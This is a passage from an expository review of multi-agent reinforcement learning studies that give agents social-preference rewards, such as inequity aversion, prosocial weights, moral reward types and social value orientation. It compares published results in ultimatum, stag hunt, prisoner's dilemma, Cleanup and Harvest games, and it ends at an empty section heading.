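When agents take turns, their payoffs are equal only over time, since one agent is ahead at any given moment. A reward function that penalizes the payoff gap at each step gives them no credit for this long-run equality. A designer who wants agents to take turns therefore has to compare payoffs over a longer period.

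### Learning to make ultimatum offers

In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) write that Fehr and Schmidt's formula only inspired Verbeeck and colleagues' agents. They used the formula itself to calculate their own agents' reward. These agents divided 100 units over 10,000 rounds, usually with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. In the two-player ultimatum game, only the proposer learned. The responder followed a fixed rule of refusing any offer that gave it negative utility, which at α = 0.6 means any offer below about 27.

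The proposer's learning algorithm keeps a bell curve over possible demands, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In each round it tries two demands, the mean itself and a random draw x from the curve, and compares the utilities u that they bring:

change in μ = λ · [(u(x) − u(μ)) / σ] · [(x − μ) / σ]

The learning rate λ is 0.05. The agents start from an equal split, so μ is 50, and σ starts at 5. If the algorithm draws 54, keeping that amount is worth 54 − 0.3 · 8 = 51.6, while keeping 50 is worth 50. The mean therefore rises by 0.05 · (1.6/5) · (4/5), or about 0.013. A second rule gradually narrows the curve as the algorithm settles on a demand.

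The demand rises gradually until the responder starts refusing, and the proposer's utility then falls from about 59 to 0. This drop can ruin the learning. Once σ has shrunk to 0.1, a single refused draw one standard deviation above the mean would lower the mean by about 30 units. De Jong and colleagues saw means as low as minus one million. For the harder games, they capped the utility difference at σ. They also pushed the algorithm towards lower demands whenever both of its demands had failed, which gives the agent knowledge it would otherwise have to learn.

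They also used a Nash bargaining game, in which all players claim a share at the same time and get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. Some of their results, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Game | Setting | Solution under the formula | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, 2 players | β = 0.7, no refusals possible | 50 / 50 | 50.1 / 49.9 |
| Ultimatum, 2 players | β = 0.3, no refusals possible | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
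| Ultimatum, 2 players | β = 0.3, refusals possible | 72.7 / 27.3 | 72.3 / 27.7 |
| Ultimatum, 3 players | β = 0.3, refusals possible | at least 15.8 each | 41 / 41 / 18 |
| Nash bargaining, 2 players | β = 0.3, refusals possible | at least 27.3 each | 48.2 / 48.2 |

The agents match the formula very closely, but the ultimatum proposers offer less than 28%, while people offer 40% on average. De Jong and colleagues call the results human-like because the agents reproduce the formula's solutions and the formula, in their view, describes people adequately.

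Much of the shortfall probably comes from giving every agent the same weights. In Blanco and colleagues' London group, about 56% of proposers had a β above 0.5. If those people offered half and the rest offered 27%, the average offer would be 40%, exactly the human figure. (This would fix the average without explaining individuals, whose offers β predicted poorly.)

Some of the fairness in the table comes from the learning process. In the three-player ultimatum game, two players take their shares in turn and the last gets what remains. The first player could have kept about 64 without provoking a refusal, but ended up with 41. The first two players were raising their demands at the same time as they learned, and those demands had reached the same level by the time the last player was close to refusing.

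In the Nash bargaining game, the two agents never used their right to refuse. Even without that right, groups of three found a valid division and kept to it in 93% of runs, since all agents get nothing if they claim too much. De Jong and colleagues did not test purely selfish agents, so their results are weak evidence that inequity aversion caused the near-equal splits they observed.

### Prosocial rewards in the stag hunt

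Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used a simpler reward that depends partly on the partner's payoff:

U = (1 − w) · own payoff + w · partner's payoff

This is Charness and Rabin's formula with a single weight. The agent is selfish at w = 0 and values both payoffs equally at w = 0.5, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call fully prosocial.

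In a stag hunt, two players can catch a stag together, or either can forage alone for a smaller but safe payoff. A player who turns up to hunt alone gets hurt. Peysakhovich and Lerer varied how badly, and with a payoff of −2 for the lone hunter the game looks like this:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Hunting together is an equilibrium here, unlike mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a player who leaves the hunt gets 1 instead of 2. But both players foraging is also an equilibrium. A selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt with probability p gets 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is at least 0.75. Otherwise it forages, which makes its partner less likely to hunt next time.

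An agent with w = 0.5 values a joint hunt at 2, joint foraging at 1, and either kind of failed hunt at −0.5. Hunting is now worth 2p − 0.5(1 − p) and foraging −0.5p + (1 − p), so the agent hunts if p is at least 0.375, half the previous threshold. Foraging is no longer safe, because it may leave the partner to hunt alone.

To see how much this helps, suppose that each agent's initial belief about its partner is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both agents start above their thresholds, they end up hunting, and if both start below, they end up foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the learning rule.

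| Pair | Both start above | Both start below |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% |
| One prosocial | 16% | 28% |
| Both prosocial | 39% | 14% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either agent's weight makes the good equilibrium easier to reach, and that a high enough weight in just one agent makes it the only stable outcome. But with the payoffs above, that weight would have to be 1, which means the agent ignores its own payoff. If the partner is sure to forage, hunting lowers the hunter's payoff by 3 and does nothing for the partner, so an agent with any smaller weight would forage too. They advise against weights above 0.5, which can lead an agent to hurt itself more than it helps its partner.

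In experiments with policy-gradient learners, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, although even two prosocial agents didn't guarantee a good outcome. A designer who cares only about their own agent's payoff may therefore still want to make it prosocial, but this works only if the partner is also learning. A selfish agent does better with a partner that doesn't adapt, and in a prisoner's dilemma the partner can exploit a prosocial agent.

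The effect also weakens in larger groups. When five agents played in a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of hunting. When all five were connected to one another, a single agent had little influence. In another five-player game, each player chose an effort level from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiple was high. Extra effort helps the others only when it comes from the one player whose effort is lowest, so caring about them seldom gives an agent a reason to try harder.

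Peysakhovich and Lerer also built multi-step versions on a 5-by-5 grid. In one, a plant gave 1 point to an agent that picked it young, or 2 points to each agent if either waited to pick it until it was mature. One prosocial agent was enough to improve results. In another, the agents had to step on a moving stag at the same moment, and one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chased whichever agent was closer. While the agents were still moving at random, that agent tended to meet the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away. The two games have similar equilibria, but an agent moving at random is much more likely to discover the benefit of cooperating in the plant game.

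### Moral rewards between pairs of agents

A more systematic comparison comes from Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They paired six types of Q-learner in three repeated games. A player's own payoff in each round was:

| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
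| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) applies the selfishness level, a measure that can be used to compare these games, to reinforcement learning. It is usually defined as the smallest fraction *a* of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's payoff to make the best outcome an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 6*a* and defecting is worth 4 + 5*a*, so the level is 1. It is also 1 in the volunteer's dilemma. In the stag hunt it is 0 because the best outcome is already an equilibrium, and the agents only have to find it.

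The six types received these rewards in each round:

| Type | Reward |
|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff |
| Utilitarian | own payoff + partner's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (gap between the payoffs ÷ sum of the payoffs) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, 0 for defecting |
| Mixed | half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating |

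These rewards replace the game's payoff. A kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating and has no other goal, so we would expect it to learn to cooperate. A harder test would add the bonus to the payoff and make the agent weigh one against the other.

Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times. The table shows how the runs ended. "Cooperative types" covers the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents, which behaved alike.

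| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative types together | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation | 100% mutual cooperation |
| Selfish with a cooperative type | selfish agent exploits in 100% | over 40% mutual cooperation | over 55% mutual cooperation |
| Selfish with selfish | 100% mutual defection | 21% mutual cooperation | 36% mutual defection |
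| Selfish with equality | 100% mutual defection | 34% mutual cooperation | 45% mutual cooperation |
| Equality with equality | 50% mutual defection | 40% mutual defection | 48% mutual defection |
| Equality with a cooperative type | equality agent exploits in 15–20% | some exploitation | 83% mutual cooperation |

The equality reward is the closest of these to inequity aversion. For two players, it depends only on one player's share of the total, so it keeps the fairness part of Ockenfels and Bolton's model and leaves out the player's own payoff. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both earn the maximum reward of 1. In the volunteer's dilemma, two equality agents ended 40% of runs in mutual defection, where each got a game payoff of 1 when they could have had 4. Against a selfish agent, the equality reward protects an agent from exploitation, because it can only match a defector's payoff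 by defecting too.

Equality agents also produced less equality than the cooperative types did, partly because they learned slowly. In longer runs, they stopped exploiting cooperative partners and gradually became fully cooperative.

In the mixed reward, the kindness term can easily outweigh the equality term. An agent that cooperates with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gets a payoff of 1 while the defector gets 4. Its reward is 0.7, with 0.2 from equality and 0.5 from kindness. Defecting earns only 0.5, all from equality. Mixed agents therefore cooperated with everyone and were exploited as often as pure kindness agents. This changed only when the weight on equality was very high.

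### The nearest things to warm glow and conditional cooperation

No one seems to have published an agent whose reward was explicitly modelled on warm glow. The closest known analogue is the kindness bonus, which rewards the act of cooperating whatever it achieves. But unlike Andreoni's donors, who also care about their own payoff, the kindness agent is rewarded only for cooperating. In Tennant and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff by 1, so an agent that received its game payoff plus a bonus above 1 would cooperate in a single round. That agent would stop cooperating if the loss rose above the bonus, whereas the kindness agent would continue however large the loss.

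Conditional cooperators cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The deontological penalty gives an agent a reason to do the first, but no reason to prefer either move against a defector, because both then earn 0. Yet these agents kept cooperating with selfish partners that defected in every run.

This behavior can't come from the reward. The agents' estimates for all moves start at 0, and after a partner defects, neither move changes them, so they stay equal. Which move the agent then makes depends on how the program breaks ties. If ties went to defection, the same reward would produce something like tit-for-tat. A designer who wants conditional cooperation from this kind of reward also has to penalize cooperating with a defector, or use one of the learning methods that lead selfish agents to reciprocate. Researchers have also used the deontological reward, with the same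 omission, to train language models.

Designers can also build conditional cooperation into an agent as a fixed tendency. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) describes a four-player public goods game with three learners built to behave as conditional cooperators. The fourth player is an agent that learns to nudge the others through its contributions. Each round, everyone has one token and the pot multiplies contributions by 1.6, so each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each player, the same rate as in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment. A fixed tendency suits a designer who wants realistic partners for another agent, and the designer doesn't have to decide why people cooperate conditionally.

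### Populations that choose their partners

Unlike agents in fixed pairs, the 16 agents in Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, could choose whom to play with. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received a payoff of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

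Besides the selfish type and four of the earlier moral types (the mixed type was left out), there were four antisocial ones:

| Antisocial type | Reward |
|---|---|
| Anti-utilitarian | −(own payoff + partner's payoff) |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting if the partner's last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 |
| Inequality | gap between the payoffs ÷ sum of the payoffs |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting, 0 for cooperating |

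Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. Cooperation reached about 70% with a majority of utilitarian or kindness agents, and about 60% with a majority of deontological agents. It was lower still with a majority of equality agents, and about as low with a majority of agents that wanted inequality. Anti-utilitarian majorities cooperated least, since mutual defection gives the smallest total payoff.

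The deontological agents cooperated almost all the time, but they tended to pick aggressive partners, which then exploited them. They may have learned to avoid cooperators because they were penalized only for defecting against a partner whose last move was cooperative. All agents made a random move 5% of the time, so a deontological agent facing a cooperator would defect by accident in 2.5% of games and lose 5 each time, an average loss of 0.125 per game. The agents couldn't avoid cooperators in the pairs experiment, where they had no choice of partner.

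Selfish agents mostly defected in every population. Their cooperation rate fell to 10% in the utilitarian population but stayed near 40% in the equality population, about the same as the equality agents' rate. Wolfe and Plotkin's condition may explain the difference. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so it benefits the player only if it raises the partner's probability of cooperating by more than 33 percentage points. Utilitarian and kindness agents cooperate regardless of what the other player does, so a selfish agent has little reason to cooperate except to attract partners. Equality agents get the most reward by matching the other player, so they are harder to exploit.

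Tennant and colleagues' populations all contained some agents with moral rewards. This matters because Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi had found in 2020 that partner selection alone can lead purely selfish agents to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin found that random noise in learning, such as when agents learn from a limited sample of opponents, can rescue cooperation among selfish agents in much the same way as differences in learning rates. But Tennant and colleagues' nine populations all had the same partner selection and learning rule, so the differences between them must come from the mix of rewards.

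Selfish pairs don't always defect either. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe simulations in which two selfish Q-learners cooperate if they revise their estimates slowly and give future rewards a high weight. The temptation to defect was small in those simulations. On a scale where mutual defection earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1, defecting on a cooperator earned 1.2. In Tennant and colleagues' first prisoner's dilemma, such a defection earned 2 on the same scale, which may be why their selfish pairs defected despite learning slowly and discounting the future only moderately.

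### When cooperation isn't a move

In a game with two moves, researchers can work out by hand what a reward favours and compare it with what the agents learned. This comparison reveals the deontological agents' unexplained generosity. In a larger environment, that generosity would be hard to distinguish from successful learning.

The drawback of this clarity is that the games come with a move labelled "cooperate". The kindness and deontological rewards depend on that label, which Cleanup lacks. A designer could reward an agent for each patch of river it cleans, but the agent would then keep cleaning when the river was already clean enough and the group needed apples. In Harvest, cooperating means leaving certain apples unpicked, so the designer would first have to decide which ones. Rewards based on payoffs, such as the utilitarian one, avoid this problem because they don't refer to particular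 actions. The equality reward avoids it too, but like Ockenfels and Bolton's share model, it breaks down in Harvest when the total payoff is zero or negative.

Small games also restrict what an agent can do about inequality. An equality agent facing a defector can only defect in return, which lowers the total payoff from 5 to 4 in the first prisoner's dilemma. The agent can't do more damage than that, because the game has no third move like the beam in Harvest.

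## Inequity aversion and concern for others in simulated worlds

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues adapted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to Cleanup and Harvest, where cooperation takes a series of moves. They put groups of five agents into each world and penalized some or all of them for being ahead of the others, which they compare to guilt, or for being behind, which they compare to envy.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

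Fehr and Schmidt wrote their formula for games that pay everyone at once. In Harvest, agents pick apples on different steps, so comparing their rewards one step at a time is misleading. Suppose two agents pick two apples between them every ten steps. If they take turns, then on each picking step one agent is an apple ahead and the other is an apple behind, so together they lose 2α + 2β over the ten steps. The total penalty is the same if one agent picks both apples, even though the other gets none.

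Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing smoothed rewards. An agent's smoothed reward, e, is a running sum of its recent rewards in which older rewards count less:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward from the world at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(n−1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

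Only the comparisons use smoothed rewards, and every agent can observe everyone's. (The 2018 paper has a misprint in the last term, with eⱼ in place of eᵢ. *Fairness over Equality* has the correct version.)

If γλ is 0.975, an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. The two agents who take turns then have smoothed rewards of about 4 each, and the gap between them stays near half an apple. If one agent picks everything, its smoothed reward is about 8 and the other's is 0, so the monopoly now brings a much larger penalty. An agent is also penalized for the same gap on every step until it fades, so a given α or β represents a stronger preference here than in a one-off game.

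However, smoothed rewards include only what an agent has already received. An agent that has spent 50 steps cleaning the river looks poor, even if it is about to return to an orchard full of apples.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The agents learned by a policy-gradient method, with 24 copies of each playing at the same time in separate copies of the world. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a high collective return and lost little to fines. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy didn't help in Cleanup.

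In Harvest, the results were reversed. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones, while a single envious agent among four selfish ones was enough to keep the apples growing. When the others picked too fast, the envious agent fell behind and fined them, and they learned to pick more slowly. Fehr and Schmidt had proved that one punisher can likewise keep three selfish players contributing in public goods games.

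Policing through fines used up so much reward that the groups' returns greatly understate how many apples they picked. Hughes and colleagues point out that punishment is similarly wasteful in laboratory experiments with people.

They explain the difference between the two worlds by arguing that guilt is a better learning signal in Cleanup and fines are a better one in Harvest. A guilty agent in Cleanup can shrink its lead fastest by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others to pick. Fines can make staying in the orchard less attractive, but they don't make cleaning more attractive, and an agent still has to discover that cleaning helps. In Harvest, an agent's lead depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly, so guilt is a noisy guide to how much to pick, whereas a fine comes when and where the agent overpicks.

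### Dictator games with apples

Hughes and colleagues also built three small games to check whether their agents behaved as Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts. Two players are in separate rooms, and one of them can press a button:

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | Moves the left player's uneaten apples to the right room | Guilty agents |
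| Give apples | Twice as many on the left | Lets the left player add apples to the right room at no cost | Guilty agents |
| Take apples | Twice as many on the left | Lets the right player remove the left player's uneaten apples | Envious agents |

Selfish agents had no reason to press any of these buttons and learned not to. In Dictate apples, the left player can choose a split by eating some apples before pressing the button. Guilty agents pressed it even though this could only reduce their own supply, much as people give away money in a dictator game. But the experiment doesn't compare the agents' splits with human ones in any detail, so it supports the claim that guilt leads agents to give, but not that they give as much as people do.

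Take apples makes the formula look less accurate as a model of people. The right player gains nothing from pressing the button, which only destroys the other player's apples. When Charness and Rabin gave people a similar choice that didn't affect their own payoff, most raised the other person's payoff instead.

### An early warning

Selfish agents fail in these worlds partly because the harm they cause is delayed. In Harvest, the loss from stripping a patch builds up over hundreds of steps and depends on what the other agents do in the meantime, so a learning algorithm has trouble connecting the loss to the picking that caused it. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem.

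Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion discourages defection early. An agent that defects usually gets ahead straight away, so guilt lowers its reward long before the apples run out. Envy works indirectly. Cooperators fall behind as soon as someone defects, which gives them a reason to fine the defector then. Fines also make it less rewarding for a cooperative agent to practise defecting long enough to become good at it.

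In a test of whether timing matters, the social part of the reward arrived late. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer helped in Harvest. Only the timing had changed, so this is the strongest evidence that timing matters.

They also offer a simple model. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount, d, and that x of the N agents cooperate. In a large group, guilt reduces the defector's reward to about

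d − β · (d − c) · x/N

The penalty grows with the number of cooperators, because the defector is ahead of more agents. Cooperation can therefore sustain itself once it is common, but starting it is harder. Hughes and colleagues require only that the weight be positive, yet by their own formula defecting is worse than cooperating only if β · x/N is greater than 1, so β must be above 1. At such weights, Fehr and Schmidt's players would burn money, and in the short run leaving apples unpicked is much the same thing. (Smoothing allows a much smaller β to have this effect, since the agent pays for each lead many times.)

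The matching argument for envy assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this in Harvest. First, keeping away from an agent that hands out fines may itself be cooperative, because it spreads the agents out. Second, policing agents are wary of hitting others who can hit back. The argument also depends on policing getting started, which is easier in Harvest because agents there learn greedy picking first.

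The paper acknowledges several limits to the method. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, which is why guilt solved Cleanup only when the whole group had it. The agents judge one another by past rewards rather than by what is likely to happen, which can mislead them in worlds where luck plays a large part. The designer must also choose how many agents of each type to include, and the right mix differs between worlds.

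### Populations with a preferred split

McKee and colleagues addressed the mix of agents directly. In place of α and β, they gave each agent a target based on social value orientation, which here means a preferred split of the rewards. They first express the current distribution of rewards as an angle:

θ = arctan(average smoothed reward of the others / own smoothed reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent has everything, 45° if it has as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it has nothing while the others have something. The agent then learns from

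U = own reward − w · |target angle − θ|

An agent with a target angle of 45° has no penalty when everyone gets the same amount, and one with a target of 90° has no penalty when the others get everything. The angle depends only on proportions, so the 45° agent's penalty is zero whether everyone has one apple or a hundred.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In uniform populations, every agent had the same target, while in mixed ones the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The agents played in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once agents pick its last apple. Equality in the table runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same amount.

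| Population | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| All 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 15° | −0.1 | 0.34 | 553.4 | 0.90 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 2.0 | 0.40 | 658.7 | 0.94 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 | 764.1 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 | 860.9 | 0.91 |
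| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

(The returns seem to be totals for all 30 agents, because the median agent in the mixed HarvestPatch populations earned only 27.8 on average. They aren't comparable with the five-agent totals in other studies.)

In Cleanup, the mixed populations averaging 75° earned more than three times as much reward as the uniformly altruistic ones, and shared it far more evenly. Each altruist wanted the others to have the apples, but someone still had to eat them. Most of the altruists specialized in helping and a few in eating, and they kept to these roles whoever else was in the group. In HarvestPatch, the uniformly altruistic populations earned the most, but a small minority of agents again received most of the reward.

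McKee and colleagues attribute the result to the diversity of the mixed populations, but their design doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations were both more varied and less extreme than the uniform altruists. Among the mixed populations, they found no significant evidence in Cleanup that a wider spread of targets made a high average more effective, and a small effect of this kind in HarvestPatch. Tuning can't explain the result, because they chose the weight w to suit uniform altruists.

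They also looked closely at one successful mixed population in each world. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed about 1.7 more units of pollution per episode for each extra degree, and tended to set off for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which reduced the pressure on any one patch. The reward didn't specify any of these habits. The agents still behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

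### Does diversity help with strangers?

An agent that has met many kinds of partner might be expected to cope better with new ones. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested this with a simpler reward and no smoothing:

reward = own reward · cos θ + others' average reward · sin θ

They trained four agents, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, on versions of the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (where the worst outcome is for both players to defect). In these versions, players walk around collecting green or red tokens, and when two players meet, each cooperates with a probability set by its share of green tokens. Selfish agents all ended up with similar mixtures of tokens, while the four agents with different angles each behaved differently, as intended.

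The same happened in a five-player game with four kinds of mushroom. Red mushrooms reward only the eater, green ones reward everyone, and blue ones reward everyone but the eater. Orange mushrooms reduce the eater's reward a little and destroy red ones. Agents with high angles ate more of the green and blue mushrooms, while those with low or negative angles ate the red ones and even the orange ones.

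Madhushani and colleagues then trained a new, selfish agent against these partners and tested it with partners it had not trained with, such as tit-for-tat players. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent tested to 1 for the best. In the stag hunt, the agent scored 0.876, compared with 0.856 for one trained with selfish partners. It had learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. But it did worse than the other agent in chicken (0.696 compared with 0.745) and in the prisoner's dilemma (0.738 compared with 0.777). In the mushroom game, their scores were almost the same. The differences are small, and the scores are averaged over three training runs.

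The reward explains the failure in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were those of the earlier test game, in which an altruist cooperates with everyone if it gives the other player's payoff at least two thirds of the weight of its own. That weight is zero at 0° and already 1.7 at 60°. Despite their varied preferences, the training partners therefore either always cooperated or always defected, and a selfish agent's best reply to both is to defect. The training did not teach it how to treat a partner that responds to its behaviour.

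### Letting evolution find the reward

Hughes and colleagues took their formula from economics and searched for weights that worked. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead used simulated evolution to find the social reward. A small neural network took in the smoothed rewards of all five agents in an episode and produced a number. The researchers added this number to an agent's ordinary reward, and the agent learned its policy from the sum. Over a longer timescale, the program copied the networks that had done well and made small random changes to the copies.

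What counted as doing well was decisive:

| Reward network | Partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random, or similarly cooperative | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected for that agent's own return | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected for that agent's own return | Similarly cooperative | High returns in both |
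| One for all five agents, selected for the group's return | Random | High returns in both |

When partners were random and evolution selected each agent's network for that agent's own success, the networks tended to become selfish. Grouping agents with similarly cooperative partners avoided this, but it required an honest measure of how cooperative each agent had been. The shared network needed no such measure and did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' hand-built reward, but it was selected on the group's total return. The agents themselves never learned from that total, which avoids some of the difficulty of working out each agent's contribution.

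The evolved networks also hint at whether Fehr and Schmidt's formula suits these worlds. Each network had two internal units. In Cleanup, one of them had almost no influence on the output, and the weights on the incoming rewards were positive. A network like that can't subtract one agent's reward from another's, so it can't represent a dislike of inequality. Wang and colleagues interpret it as making other agents' rewards rewarding, which is closer to altruism. In Harvest, the two units had large and opposite effects. They suggest that agents in this world needed a more complicated reward to keep them from overpicking.

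They also tried a forward-looking version, in which the network took in the rewards agents expected instead of those they had recently received. This version was generally worse and less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict their rewards well.

### Altruism and fairness together

A different forward-looking reward comes from Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. (They presented it at a conference in 2022 and posted it online in July 2026, so it is older than it may look.) They used the flexible form of altruism described earlier, with each agent's return from the current step to the end of the episode in place of its payoff. (Later rewards are discounted, and a similar term handles negative returns.)

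In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues give the other agent's return a weight, a, of 0.7 and set k, which controls how much the smaller return counts, to 0.2. An agent's utility is 10 if both agents get 10, but only about 0.05 if it gets 20 and the other gets nothing, although the total is the same. As with any formula of this type, an agent's utility never falls when the other agent gains, so the agent has no reason to fine anyone out of envy.

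They trained pairs of agents in both worlds. To make Cleanup harder, they had half of all attempts to clean fail. The returns below are for both agents together over 1,000 steps:

| Reward | Cleanup return | Runs where both agents cleaned | Harvest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 9 of 10 | 720 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 180 | 0 of 10 | 580 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 2 of 10 | 430 |
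| Own reward only | 120 | 0 of 10 | 490 |

Agents that learned from the average reward cleaned almost as much in total, but one of them did all the work. Agents with stronger altruism cleaned more, and agents with stronger fairness divided the work and the apples more evenly without increasing their total effort. In Harvest, altruism mattered much more than fairness, because the agents' returns were nearly equal anyway.

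This evidence against inequity aversion is inconclusive. The dilemma is milder with two agents than with five, because a selfish agent gets a large share of the apples its cleaning produces and so has a good reason to clean. The Harvest comparison used only one random seed per method. Wei and colleagues also tuned the settings of their own reward but don't describe tuning those of the inequity-averse agents. They acknowledge that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, and that the other agent's rewards are just noise when an agent's own actions don't affect them.

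### Human preferences or better feedback?

By 2026, researchers were using these methods mainly as baselines for new ones. *Fairness over Equality* compares its own rewards with inequity aversion and with McKee and colleagues' version of social value orientation, in worlds where agents have unequal abilities or rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retrained Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents with a newer learning algorithm. In Cleanup with five agents, they got these results, averaged over eight runs:

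| Reward | Collective return | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 |
| Benevolence (others' average smoothed reward added) | 1,530 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion with a look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The 2018 method still works in Cleanup, but it isn't the most productive. This leaves open how much of its success comes from the human preference it copies and how much from giving agents earlier and more frequent feedback.

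Hughes and colleagues' delay test shows that the timing of the feedback matters. Some of the benefit may not come from social preferences. In a seven-agent version of Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues included agents whose only extra reward was a multiple of their own smoothed reward. These agents ignored everyone else, yet their collective return was 302, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents. Their poorest member also did better than the poorest member of any group with a social preference.

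But frequent feedback isn't enough by itself; it also has to point towards behaviour that helps the group. McKee and colleagues' 45° and 90° agents received social feedback equally often, but in Cleanup the 45° agents earned almost nothing while the 90° agents earned 563.8. Guilt and envy also use the same smoothed rewards, yet each helped mainly in one world. The feedback doesn't always have to come early, either. Wei and colleagues' agents learned from returns over the rest of the episode, with no early warning, and still cooperated, although only in pairs.

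The case for Fehr and Schmidt's particular formula is weaker. An evolutionary search found a reward for Cleanup that works about as well without comparing agents, and plain benevolence produced more apples than inequity aversion. The formula does seem to produce a fairer division. Under benevolence, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

Even that advantage depends on what the agents compare. Mohamed and colleagues found that a strong penalty for being ahead made agents stop eating, because anyone who had just picked an apple seemed far ahead of the agents cleaning the river. Their look-ahead adds an estimate of each agent's future rewards to the record of its past rewards, so those cleaning the river get credit for the apples that are about to grow. The look-ahead doubled the collective return, and the poorest agent earned more than under any other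 reward in the table. The preference for equality was the same with and without the look-ahead, so the gain came entirely from a better measure of who was ahead. Wang and colleagues' forward-looking version had done worse, but it replaced the record of past rewards instead of adding to it.

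## Agents trained to reciprocate

Inequity-averse agents respond to gaps in reward, whatever caused them, whereas an agent that reciprocates has to respond to what its partner did. Researchers have tried to produce reciprocating agents by rewarding them for reciprocating, by programming them to switch between two learned policies, and by designing the training so that they learn to reciprocate with no reward term for it.

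### Paying agents to match others

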